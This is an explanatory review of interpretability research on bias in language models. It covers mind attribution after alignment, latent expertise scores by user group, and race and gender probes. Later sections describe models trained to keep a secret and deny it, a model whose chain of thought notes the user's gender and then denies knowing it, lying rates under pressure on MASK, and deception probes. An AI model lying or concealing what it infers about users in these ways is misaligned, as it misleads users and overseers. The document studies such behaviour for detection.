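Alignment training can change how models attribute minds, as well as which candidates they prefer. Developers often train models not to claim that they are conscious. In two 2026 papers, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* and *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues investigated whether safety training also affects how models attribute minds to other things.

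To approximate models without safety training, they removed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests from three aligned models, Llama-3-8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. They didn't train any models to deny consciousness. They then asked the models to rate, from 0 to 10, the extent to which various things have minds, intentions, emotions and similar qualities. The table shows the average ratings from the second paper, along with those of 500 people in the United States.

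| What the questions were about | Aligned models | Refusal direction removed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 1.86 |
| Mountains, oceans and other natural things | 2.26 | 4.33 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | not asked |

Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training makes models less inclined to attribute minds to non-human things. However, the aligned models' ratings were lower than people's only for animals. Removing the refusal direction brought the animal rating closer to people's but raised the ratings for chatbots, technology and natural things well above people's. The low animal rating came from the Gemma models, which averaged about 3, while Llama's 6.23 almost matched the human average.

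The researchers also found a direction that separates affirming from denying one's own consciousness, and steered the models along it. This raised the non-human ratings even more, to around 7. A model's claims about its own mind therefore seem connected to its claims about other minds, but the researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that suppressing the first causes the change in the second.

Activations before and after alignment were compared in only one model, Llama-3-8B. Averaged over layers, the angle between the direction for refusing harmful requests and the direction for saying that non-human things have minds widened from 100 to 110 degrees, so the two directions became more opposed. The direction for correctly inferring what other people think or want stayed at 86 degrees from the refusal direction. Questions about the physical properties of the same non-human things, such as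 a robot's durability, produced no significant shift either. In this model, alignment appears to have changed how existing directions relate to each other rather than erasing one of them.

It is unclear whether any of this affects how models regard people. In the second paper, removing the refusal direction raised the rating for humans by 0.57 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). The first paper found a borderline significant rise of 0.74 points (p = 0.050). With only three questions about humans and three models, a modest effect would be easy to miss.

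The questions also asked about "humans" in general, and a model could rate humans highly while attributing less agency or emotion to some groups than to others. The researchers built the direction for attributing minds from statements about chatbots, technology, nature and animals, so the geometric result doesn't cover human groups either. Asking base and aligned models the same questions about named groups would test for what Kronfeldner calls the denial of humanity in the property sense.

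### Where the results conflict

Sun and colleagues found that alignment made a model represent race less, while Wang and colleagues found that it gave race more influence. The difference is probably due to the prompts. Wang and colleagues' résumés stated each candidate's race, but "black" in Sun and colleagues' word lists could mean a colour. When Sun and colleagues used names instead, alignment strengthened the racial reading and the model's pairings favoured the Black names, much as models in the hiring study favoured Black candidates. The dialect research is consistent with this explanation, since human feedback improved what models said when the prompt named race but not how they judged speakers of African American English.

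*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) is harder to reconcile with this account. Models predicted how people with two stated traits, such as being Black and Republican, would answer survey questions. The models usually responded as if the person had only one of the traits. In base Llama-3.1-8B, race prevailed 10.8 percentage points less often than real survey answers warranted. Alignment training changed this gap by only 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error, and Mistral-7B gave similar results.

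This study measures the influence of race relative to that of another trait, such as party or age. Because the prompts stated race plainly, one might have expected alignment to increase its influence. But if alignment makes a model respond more to both traits, the balance between them can stay the same, much as the value of race in months of experience changed little in the hiring study. The tasks also differ, since predicting what a group thinks doesn't involve favouring anyone.

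The effects of alignment may also vary by group and task, possibly in part because of the reward models used in training. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that 12 of 16 reward models significantly preferred stereotyped sentences about gender and none preferred the reverse, while their preferences on race were evenly divided. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes earlier work on OLMo-7B in which instruction tuning reduced some gender disparities but preserved stereotypes about occupations. A model could associate nursing with women and still favour a woman who applies for an engineering job.

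Base models are bad at following instructions, which also complicates all comparisons of their behaviour with that of aligned models. Llama 3's base model agreed with 49.6 percent of explicit stereotypes, about the rate expected from guessing. Its aligned version may have become less biased, or it may only have become better at following instructions.

A base model's activations can reveal tendencies that its answers don't. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studied models that change their answers to follow cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer. Most of the base models almost never followed the cues, but their activations contained a weak version of the direction behind this behavior, and alignment made it three to five times stronger. The study tested cues rather than social groups and covered a single family of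 models, but something similar could explain why the preferences in hiring are so weak before alignment.

A more direct test would be to find the direction for race in a base model and erase it from the aligned version while that version compares résumés. If this closed the gap between Black and white candidates, alignment would have given an existing representation more influence. If erasure closed the gap only with a direction taken from the aligned model, training would have changed the representation or created a new one. Du has shown that a truthfulness direction from the base model also works for interventions on the aligned one.

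## Differences in how competent a model takes a user to be

Someone who asks a chatbot how to reverse a linked list may be a professional programmer or a beginner, and a good answer depends on which. Fuentes and Mueller tested whether a user's gender, race or income changes how competent a model represents them to be, and whether it also changes the model's answers. They report that the models' internal representations of competence often differed between groups even when the answers did not. If so, a model could pass every test of its outputs and still contain a bias. However, the evidence is mixed, and some of its weaknesses affect most research that infers a model's attitudes from its activations.

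### From expert sentences to a score

Fuentes and Mueller wrote two sets of sentences that don't mention a profession. The expert set includes "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and the novice set includes "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". They subtracted the average novice activation from the average expert activation at a middle layer to get an expertise direction. A user's expertise score is the projection of the prompt's last-token activation onto that direction.

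GPT-5 wrote 2,000 work questions for 20 common occupations, ranging from what an apprentice might ask to what a veteran might ask. The researchers added a line about the user to each question, which either did or didn't name a profession that fitted the question. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B and collected five answers to each question.

They scored the answers for reading level, which is the average of two standard formulas:

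Flesch–Kincaid grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

Dale–Chall score = 0.1579 × percentage of difficult words + 0.0496 × words per sentence

A difficult word is one that isn't on a list of words familiar to fourth-grade students. Suppose an answer of 100 words has 5 sentences, 160 syllables and 30 difficult words. The formulas give 11.1 and 5.7, and the reading level is their average, 8.4. Texts from a collection that presents each article at three levels for learners of English averaged 8.8, 10.0 and 10.7, so the measure responds to difficulty. It doesn't show whether an answer leaves out something useful.

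In the causal diagram connecting these measurements, the question and the line about the user affect the expertise score, which affects the answer and therefore its reading level. The researchers allow profession, education and being an adult or a child to change the score, but not race, gender or socioeconomic status. They call a model biased if any of the last three changes either the score or the reading level. If the diagram is right, a group difference in the score should lead to a difference in the answers unless something else cancels it out.

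### What steering changed

Steering towards expertise raised the reading level of the answers, and steering away from it lowered it. In one published example, a developer asks what to include in a first pull request (a proposed change to shared code). Steered towards the novice end, Llama begins by explaining what a pull request is. Without steering, it skips the definition and recommends a small, well-documented contribution. Steered towards the expert end, it calls the first pull request "a significant milestone", and its answer is wordier but not obviously more advanced.

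Fuentes and Mueller also steered the models on a version of Karvonen and Marks's résumé task. The table shows the percentage of candidates each model would hire.

| Model | Steered towards novice | No steering | Steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

The direction can clearly affect hiring, although pushing Gemma-2-9B towards the expert end made no difference. A second direction, taken from pairs of résumés that did or didn't suit the job, moved Llama's hiring rate from 2.7 to 100 percent. This is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had in effect selected the direction for its influence on hiring by choosing the layer and token at which it most favoured "Yes" over "No" on 20 prompts of the same kind.

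These results don't show that the expertise direction affects answers when it varies by a normal amount. For the work questions, the researchers added or subtracted five to ten times the difference between the expert and novice averages. The difference along this direction between "I'm a man" and "I'm a woman" is presumably far smaller.

### Differences between groups

The score mostly changed as it should with relevant facts about the user. It was higher in nearly every occupation when the user's profession fitted the question, higher for adults than for children, and higher for college graduates than for other users, except in Gemma-2-2B.

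How competent the models took a user to be also varied with facts that should have been irrelevant. Gemma-2-2B gave white and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to low-income, Hispanic and Black users, and considerably lower ones to white men. These patterns differ from the stereotypes one would expect and from each other, though both models come from the same developer. Stating a relevant profession narrowed the gaps in Gemma-2-2B and Llama but often widened them in Gemma-2-9B.

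The reading level of the answers hardly changed with gender or race, except that it was slightly but consistently higher for Asian users. But all three models wrote at a higher level for users who said they had a high income, and this held in most occupations.

The income result doesn't fit the causal diagram very well. Gemma-2-9B gave low-income users high expertise scores but still wrote them simpler answers. If the score caused the gap in reading level, those users should have received more complex answers. Something other than the expertise direction must be lowering the reading level in that model, perhaps an association between low income and plain language.

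The base models ranked the groups' expertise in much the same order as the instruction-tuned versions did, though with lower scores. Instruction tuning did, however, widen the gaps in reading level by age and education and introduce one by income. Wang and colleagues found something similar for hiring, where alignment training mostly gave more influence to tendencies that were already there.

### Where the paper disagrees with itself

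According to the text, race and gender affect the expertise score. But according to the caption of the chart that shows both measures, there were no significant differences between gender and race groups. The caption may refer only to reading levels, in which case it agrees with the text, but this isn't specified.

The conflicting results on hiring are harder to reconcile. According to the main text, the internal signals differed between groups although the hiring rates did not. According to the appendix, neither differed significantly, so the hiring task shows no divergence between the two. Gemma-2-9B's average expertise scores, for example, ranged only from 67.01 for Black men to 67.28 for white men.

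The job candidates Llama rejected had slightly higher expertise scores than the ones it accepted (0.17 compared with 0.16). Fuentes and Mueller suggest that Llama relies more on attributes such as adaptability and teamwork. However, steering against collaboration lowered its hiring rate only to 85.4 percent, and steering against adaptability only to 88.5 percent, while steering against expertise lowered it to 41.2 percent. The steering vectors may differ in length, so this comparison isn't exact. Still, Llama's expertise direction seems to have a large effect on its hiring decisions when steered, but almost no relation to the decisions it makes without steering.

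Fuentes and Mueller also don't report a baseline for trivial changes in wording. Any change in wording moves the activations, usually partly along any given direction, so adding "For reference, I'm left-handed" would probably shift the expertise score too. Abdullah and Orji compared the effect of dialect with that of descriptions such as "likes red", and the same comparison would be easy to make here. Fuentes and Mueller don't report the effect of steering along random directions either.

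All three models date from 2024 and have at most nine billion parameters. Fuentes and Mueller say they want to show that biases can be located this way, not that every model has them, and their results can't support more than that.

### What a direction's name leaves out

Researchers name a direction after the contrast they used to find it, but the examples may also differ in other ways. The expert sentences are more confident than the novice ones, so the expertise direction may partly track confidence. Fuentes and Mueller made directions for other traits and found that most of them, including leadership and motivation, pointed much the same way as the expertise direction, but the one for experience did not. In both Gemma models, accepted candidates scored slightly lower on experience than rejected ones, which is odd if the directions measure what their names suggest.

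Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, measured this kind of mixing. They steered Llama-3.1-8B to change its answers about one trait of the user, such as gender. This flipped 78 percent of the answers about that trait, but also 37 percent of those about the other 12 traits.

Two older experiments on grammar show how researchers came to distrust probes. The first tested what a probe can learn by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also introduced the control task mentioned earlier, in which they trained the same probes to predict a part of speech assigned at random to each word.

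A linear probe was right 97.2 percent of the time on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones. A larger probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the larger one, so the larger probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Barez and colleagues still recommend testing probes on random labels in their 2026 survey. The test matters less for the expertise direction, because a difference of two averages has little capacity to memorize.

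The other experiment bears more directly on Fuentes and Mueller's work, because it tests whether a model uses the information a probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a model that predicts words from their context. They trained a probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this until no new probe did better than guessing the most common label. They then checked how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

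| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right before removal | Words right after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

In the last row, a probe found the starts of phrases far more accurately than guessing, which would be right 59 percent of the time, yet BERT predicted words slightly better without that information. Across the properties, how well a probe could read a property was not significantly related to how much BERT depended on it. The test applies only to the layer where the information is removed, and Elazar and colleagues think BERT may have used the information about phrases in an earlier layer.

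*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a 2025 study of image models that count objects, found middle-layer activations that affected the model's count even though a probe could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for the objects, but changing those activations had no effect on the answer.

Fuentes and Mueller steered their models but did not test the effect of removing a direction. Their data would suit such a test because they include some gaps in reading level. If erasing the expertise direction closed the gap between adults and children, the models would be using it to judge how simply to write. If erasing it also closed the gap between high and low incomes, the income gap would depend on perceived expertise after all, at least in the two models where the scores don't already contradict this.

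### Traits that users don't mention

A chatbot may infer traits that few users state, such as income or race, and researchers call these inferences its user model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a user model in LLaMa2Chat-13B. They had language models write thousands of conversations while playing users of different ages, genders, education levels and socioeconomic statuses, and trained probes that identified these traits with 94 to 98 percent accuracy on held-out conversations.

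Steering showed that the traits could affect the model's advice. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the model suggested direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's status to low, it said there were no direct flights. A reading-level formula wouldn't detect that difference, though it would matter a good deal to the traveller.

Chen and colleagues then built a dashboard that let 19 participants see and change the user model during a conversation. Averaged over the conversation, its readings were correct 70.4 percent of the time for men and 58.6 percent for women. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses while the dashboard showed him as female. Harding's last criterion for a representation requires this kind of mistake, in which the model's answers follow the gender it inferred rather than the user's actual gender. Three participants also got more detailed answers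 after setting their gender to male. These are anecdotes about a model from 2023, and participants steered the model when they changed the setting, but they suggest where to look for effects that measuring reading level would miss.

Role-playing language models generated the conversations used to train these probes, so the conversations probably conveyed gender or class largely through stereotypes. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) separated stated traits from stereotypes. They trained their probes only on introductions in which the user either stated a trait or gave no information. They then ran templated conversations in which the user stated no trait but talked about things that people associate with a group, such as miso soup.

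After six rounds of such topics, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified users as Asian in 98.8 percent of conversations, up from 7.4 percent with neutral topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6 percent. When the user asked "What is my race?", the answers hardly changed, and no model named the stereotyped group more than 2 percent of the time. Less direct requests could reveal the inference. When asked for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture, Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

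The probe results alone would be weak evidence, because a probe that has learned to detect "I am Asian" might also respond to a conversation about Asian food without the model having inferred anything about the user. Gemma's probe was also somewhat erratic, and for age it drifted towards "child" even in neutral conversations. The festival story is better evidence, since the model had to attribute a culture to the user to write it. So here a difference inside the model showed up in one kind of output but not in another.

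Even when users stated their gender, the probes for Llama indicated the wrong one up to 38.6 percent of the time if the users then discussed interests stereotypical of another gender. Steering towards the stated identity corrected this well. For users who hadn't stated their identity, steering towards "no information" generally failed, and the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

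### Directions that don't carry over between prompts

Holmov and colleagues tested probes of this type on real conversations. Their probes scored 0.98 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, when users stated their traits or gave obvious hints, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on them. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Nobody knew the real users' traits, so a probe counted as right if it matched the model's own multiple-choice guess about the user. Even with that caveat, differences between "I'm a woman" and "I'm a man" probably reveal little about how a model represents women and men who never mention their gender.

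Race directions have the same problem. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, gave two small models invented profiles of university and job applicants in which only the name suggested race. In Gemma 2B, they looked for a 500-dimension part of the 2,048-dimension activation that they could swap between two applicants with the same effect as swapping their names. Swapping the best part they found gave the same decision as swapping the names 85 percent of the time. Replacing this part with its average over all races reduced the bias in admissions by more than half.

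To compute their bias score, they count acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, take the standard deviation of the decisions for the same profile under four races, average over profiles, and multiply by 100. The score runs from 0 to 50. The table shows the results of applying the part found in ordinary admissions prompts to other prompts.

| New setting | Bias before | Bias after | Change in acceptance rate, points |
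|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4.3 |
| Admissions, with the profile as a list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37.2 |
| Admissions, with race stated | 22.3 | 4.8 | +20.5 |

The bias fell in every row, but only the hiring result is a success. With a bulleted list, Gemma rejected almost everyone, so there could be little unequal treatment. With race stated, averaging the entire activation worked about as well, so the effect wasn't specific to the race part. Even for hiring, removing random dimensions brought the score down to 4.0. Transfer was weaker still in the other model, LLaMA 3.2 3B.

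Gemma's decisions also depended on whether the applicant's name suggested their race or the profile stated it. When names suggested race, Gemma admitted applicants with white names most often, at 62 percent. When the profile stated race, it admitted 19 percent of white applicants and at least 57 percent of every other group. A single representation of race with a fixed effect on decisions could not produce both results.

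Karvonen and Marks had more success. They derived their directions from short scenarios, and the directions still worked on résumés. Their method may partly explain the difference, because they edited every layer and token of larger models, while Nguyen and Tan edited one token at one layer.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, suggest why race might not have a single direction. They trained separate probes on clinical notes that named a patient's race and on notes that only hinted at it, such as by mentioning an interpreter. In Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probes for named race pointed towards words such as "Asian" and "African", while the probes for hints pointed towards particular countries. For white patients, the direction found from hints pointed towards "Russia", because Russian was the most common language among the white patients in that data.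 It would therefore be badly misleading to call it the direction for whiteness.

### Does a difference matter if it never shows?

Fuentes and Mueller think a latent bias might resurface, since adversarial prompts and further fine-tuning sometimes bring back behaviour that training had suppressed. A developer who monitored activations could then catch the bias before it affected any user. They present this as a possibility and did not test it. The résumé experiments offer some support, since models that looked fair with a basic prompt showed large gaps once the prompt described a real company. So do the missing flights to Hawaii, because a bias that seems to have no effect may affect something nobody measured.

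Hu and colleagues, by contrast, argue that representing race is not a problem in itself, and that bias arises when a model applies what it has learned about race where race is irrelevant. This is convincing for race but less so for expertise, because a model has to know what "Hispanic" means but doesn't need to place Hispanic users lower on a scale of competence. Even so, the lower score might reflect knowledge of a stereotype or the ordinary side effects of changing a word, and if every internal difference counted as bias, every model would be biased.

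Kronfeldner's minimalist standard counts regarding people as less than human as dehumanization even when nobody acts on it, but it presupposes that somebody does regard them that way. It therefore supports Fuentes and Mueller less than it may seem to. A projection onto a direction is evidence that a model regards a user as less competent only if the model uses that direction as an estimate of competence, which has to be tested by looking at the model's behaviour. Effects on a model's behaviour are therefore part of the evidence that an attitude exists, as well as a reason to care about it.

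On the present evidence, a latent difference justifies testing a model's outputs more widely, but it isn't enough to conclude that the model treats anyone unfairly. Researchers could learn more from a fairly modest experiment. They could measure the gap in expertise score between two groups of users, steer the model by that amount instead of five or ten times the expert–novice difference, and compare the effect with that of steering equally far in random directions. They would need to check recommendations, omissions and the amount of detail as well as reading level. If nothing changed, the gap would be too small to matter in those tasks. If the advice got worse, the model would have a bias that the reading-level test had missed.

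## A model trained to deny what it knows about a user, and tests of honesty

In Neplenbroek and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a story that fitted the user's apparent culture, but almost never named the user's race when asked. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (2025) also reports that models encode and act on demographics they infer from context. Such a gap between what a model says and what it seems to represent has three possible explanations.

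The model may be lying, meaning it represents its own answer as false. It may have no access to the information, because whatever shapes the story never reaches the computation that produces the answer about race. Or the measurement may be wrong, since a chat about Japanese food could lead to a story about Asian food even if the model had inferred nothing about the user.

Researchers can test whether a model has access to its representation of a user by changing that representation and checking whether the model's report changes too. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it* describes how steering a model's activations towards the user's correct age group made its reports of the user's age more accurate, while steering away from that group made them less accurate. This suggests that reports about age depend on the representation of age, although steering might just make certain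 age words more likely.

If a probe of an ordinary model indicates that the user is a woman, but the model outputs "I don't know" when asked the user's gender, researchers have no independent record of what the model had inferred to check either against.

### Planting a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models to keep a secret the researchers already knew. They fine-tuned two versions of Gemma 2 9B on 500 questions whose best answer depends on the user's gender. For example, when a user asks how much iron to eat, one version learns to recommend 18 mg a day, which suits most women under 50, and the other 8 mg, which suits men. Another 150 examples taught the models to refuse when users asked for their own gender. A typical reply was "I have no information about your gender".

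The researchers checked that the models had learned the secret by asking them 400 questions, each with one right answer for women and another for men. The trained models did about as well as the original Gemma when its prompt stated the user's gender. But one of the published test questions is about iron again, so the test may show only that the models learned a set of answers close to those in training.

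A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, was then used as an auditor to uncover the secret. It was told that the other model had learned the user's gender, but not which gender. It saw one exchange and the output of one method for extracting the secret, then guessed male or female. Random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the results when the user asked about gender directly.

| What the auditor saw besides the exchange | Correct guesses |
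|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.5% |
| Reply written after random noise was added to the activations | 57.1% |
| Words whose vectors were closest to the activations | 57.9% |
| Words a middle layer would predict next | 66.2% |
| Descriptions of the most active features | 87.0% |
| Text the model had continued instead of answering a question | 95.5–97.7% |

The descriptions of sparse autoencoder features did much better than the other ways of reading activations. When the auditor instead saw the words most similar to the same features, it was right only 60.7 percent of the time. A poor result can therefore come from how a tool presents information, even when the model has that information.

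To check that the clues came from the secret and not from the questions, the researchers applied the same tools to the original Gemma, a cleaner control than most experiments on real biases have. On ordinary questions, guesses based on feature descriptions were correct 85.4 percent of the time for the trained models and exactly 50 percent of the time for the original.

Prompting still did better than any method that read activations. The models had learned to refuse direct questions, but they revealed the secret when the task took another form. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also learn the secret through an ordinary conversation of several turns. A user might even learn it by asking a single question about iron.

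The mixture of training data also affected the results. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained two of their models, the gender model and one that kept a secret word, without unrelated conversations. This left traces in the activations that made reading the activations unrealistically effective at revealing the secret word. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation. A bias from pre-training may leave an even fainter trace, since it comes from scattered text rather than 500 examples chosen to teach it.

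### Whether the denial is a lie

The experiment shows that a model can use information it denies having, but not whether the model represents the denial as false. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false, and points out that a model trained to make a false statement may come to believe it or may learn it as a reflex. The gender model could have learned to recommend 18 mg of iron and to refuse questions about gender as two unconnected habits.

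Cooney and colleagues studied seven families of models trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They also tested whether models trained on a user's gender would assume the same gender in unfamiliar tasks. The Gemma models did this much less reliably than the models that Cooney's team trained.

Their versions use Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which reason in writing before they answer. In one example, the user asks for a French translation of a few sentences about going to a bakery. The model notes in its reasoning that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. When the user asks whether the model believes they are male or female, the model again writes in its reasoning that the user is female, adds that it should deny knowing this, and then denies it in the visible answer.

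This is much better evidence of lying, because the model contradicts its answer in the same run. A chain of thought can be unfaithful, but this one also matches the French. However, the researchers trained the model on examples of exactly this kind of reasoning. They gave the original model written instructions describing the secret, collected its responses, had GPT-5.5 edit them slightly, and then trained it on the edited responses without the instructions.

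A commercial chatbot that says it doesn't know a user's race has more likely learned to say so from examples of good refusals, as the Gemma models did. Its denial may therefore be better explained as a learned reflex than as a lie, though nobody can tell from the denial alone.

### Putting activations into words

Since 2024, researchers have also trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a copy of the model they want to study. They insert activations from the original into the copy's prompt and ask a question in plain English, such as what gender the text most likely refers to.

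The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation. If the placeholder's own activation is *h* and the inserted one is *v*, the oracle continues from

*h*′ = *h* + |*h*| × *v* / |*v*|

where the bars stand for length. With *h* = (3, 4) and *v* = (0, 2), for example, the lengths are 5 and 2, so *h*′ = (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). Matching the lengths in this way lets an oracle read activations from different layers without separate adjustments.

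The oracle is trained on about a million examples. In most of them, it predicts which words come just before or after the activations. In the rest, it answers questions about instructions given to the original model or yes-or-no questions about a text. None of the training activations come from a model with a secret.

On Cywiński and colleagues' gender models, the oracle was right 97.0 percent of the time, or 99.5 percent when it was given only the last ten tokens. It did ten points better than the feature descriptions and about as well as the best prompting. However, its training included deciding whether a text was about a man or a woman, which is fairly similar to this test. On the models that kept a secret word, it was right only 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier way of reading their activations.

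Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrong and hasn't learned to express uncertainty. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found more problems when they tried the published oracles on Qwen3 models. In one test on reasoning problems, 49.4 percent of 77 answers were vague or generic.

They also tested whether an oracle reads anything beyond nearby words. They wrote pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They found 54 phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in the model's work on both versions of a problem. The oracle gave the same classification in both versions for 53 of the 54 phrases, and it never correctly identified the missing fact.

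Newer oracles make fewer mistakes. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data and supplied activations from several layers, among other changes. This raised a score for not inventing details from 68.8 to 84.6 percent. Asking the same question repeatedly also helps. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time. When the researchers kept only the cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3 percent, but they discarded four fifths of the cases. Bauer and colleagues say that even their improved oracles hallucinate frequently.

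Agreement between answers wouldn't be enough for attitudes to social groups, because the oracle is itself a language model with its own associations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier tool of this kind on questions such as which currency a country uses. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64 percent accuracy both when it read activations and when it saw only the original text. A correct answer was therefore no evidence that the tool had gained any information from the activations.

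Suppose a researcher takes a model's activations from a résumé with Julia's name on it, inserts them into an oracle, and asks whether the model thinks she would manage people badly. If the oracle says yes, it may be reading the activations, or it may be applying its own stereotype to a text about a woman. Ten matching answers would not show which, because either could produce them. A useful check would be to ask the oracle the same question without inserting any activations.

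The oracle for the gender models also had an advantage because Karvonen and colleagues trained it from the original Gemma, which didn't have the secret. An oracle for stereotypes would lack this advantage, since stereotypes mostly come from pre-training and the oracle would share them with the model it describes. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe…* studied this problem by training oracles from models that already had an unusual habit, and the oracles rarely identified it.

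Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method in which one copy of a model describes an activation in words and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, so a description that is merely plausible should do badly. In a test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive, auditors identified the motive 12 to 15 percent of the time with this tool and less than 3 percent of the time without it. The descriptions can be false; one referred to a white jacket that the text didn't mention. Anthropic therefore looks for recurring themes in the descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods.

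### Comparing neutral answers with answers under pressure

Honesty can be tested without reading activations. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model a neutral question about a fact, then put it in a situation that gives it a reason to say something false, and compare the answers. They treat the neutral answer as the model's belief and define a lie as a statement that differs from this belief and that the model intends the recipient to accept as true. They choose situations, such as press statements, in which a false claim would mislead someone, rather than testing for intent separately.

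Suppose, for example, that a country's official figures show that immigrants have a lower conviction rate than people born there. A researcher asks the model three times whether immigrants' rate is higher or lower, and adds two indirect questions to check that its view is consistent. The researcher then asks it to write a leaflet for a campaign that blames immigrants for crime. A separate model reads all the responses and records which group each one presents as having the higher rate.

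| Neutral answers | Leaflet | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | Honest | Accurate |
| Lower | Higher | Lie | Accurate |
| Higher | Higher | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Lower | No clear claim | Evasive | Accurate |
| Inconsistent | Any | No belief | No belief |

Ren and colleagues want to measure honesty separately from accuracy, so by their measure a model that sincerely holds a false and prejudiced belief counts as honest. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so evasive answers don't lower it either, and a model that refused to say anything definite about any group would score 100 percent.

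The full benchmark has 1,500 examples. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six kinds of pressure, which include asking a model to make up statistics and to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. Ren and colleagues list lying rates for ten models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6 percent of examples, GPT-4o lied in 44.5 percent, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0 percent. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't describe current ones.

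Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to lie more, with a rank correlation of −0.60 between computing power and honesty. Some of these results may be slightly inaccurate, because people who checked 150 examples by hand agreed with the automated verdict 86.4 percent of the time.

MASK assumes that a model answers neutral questions sincerely. The gender models would break this assumption because they deny knowing the user's gender even when the question is neutral. The benchmark would record the denial as their belief and would not flag it as dishonest.

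The same problem affects questions about whether women are worse managers. Alignment training rewards one answer to questions of this kind, though a researcher may consider them neutral. Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out subjective and widely debated questions.

### Training a probe to detect lies

A deception probe works like the gender probe in the earlier example, but it sorts answers into honest and dishonest. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses labelled transcripts from Liars' Bench, a collection of model replies. There, a reply counts as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model then got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. One probe is trained for each of four models and also tested on types of lie absent from its training data.

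Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the best-known probe of this kind, training it on pairs of prompts that led a model to be honest or dishonest. They reported that it caught at least 96 percent of lies while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest replies. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the cutoff. When they corrected it, the share of lies caught fell to 73.2 percent.

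Such a probe can still raise many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 replies are lies. The corrected probe would catch about 73 of the lies but would also flag 99 of the 9,900 honest replies, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

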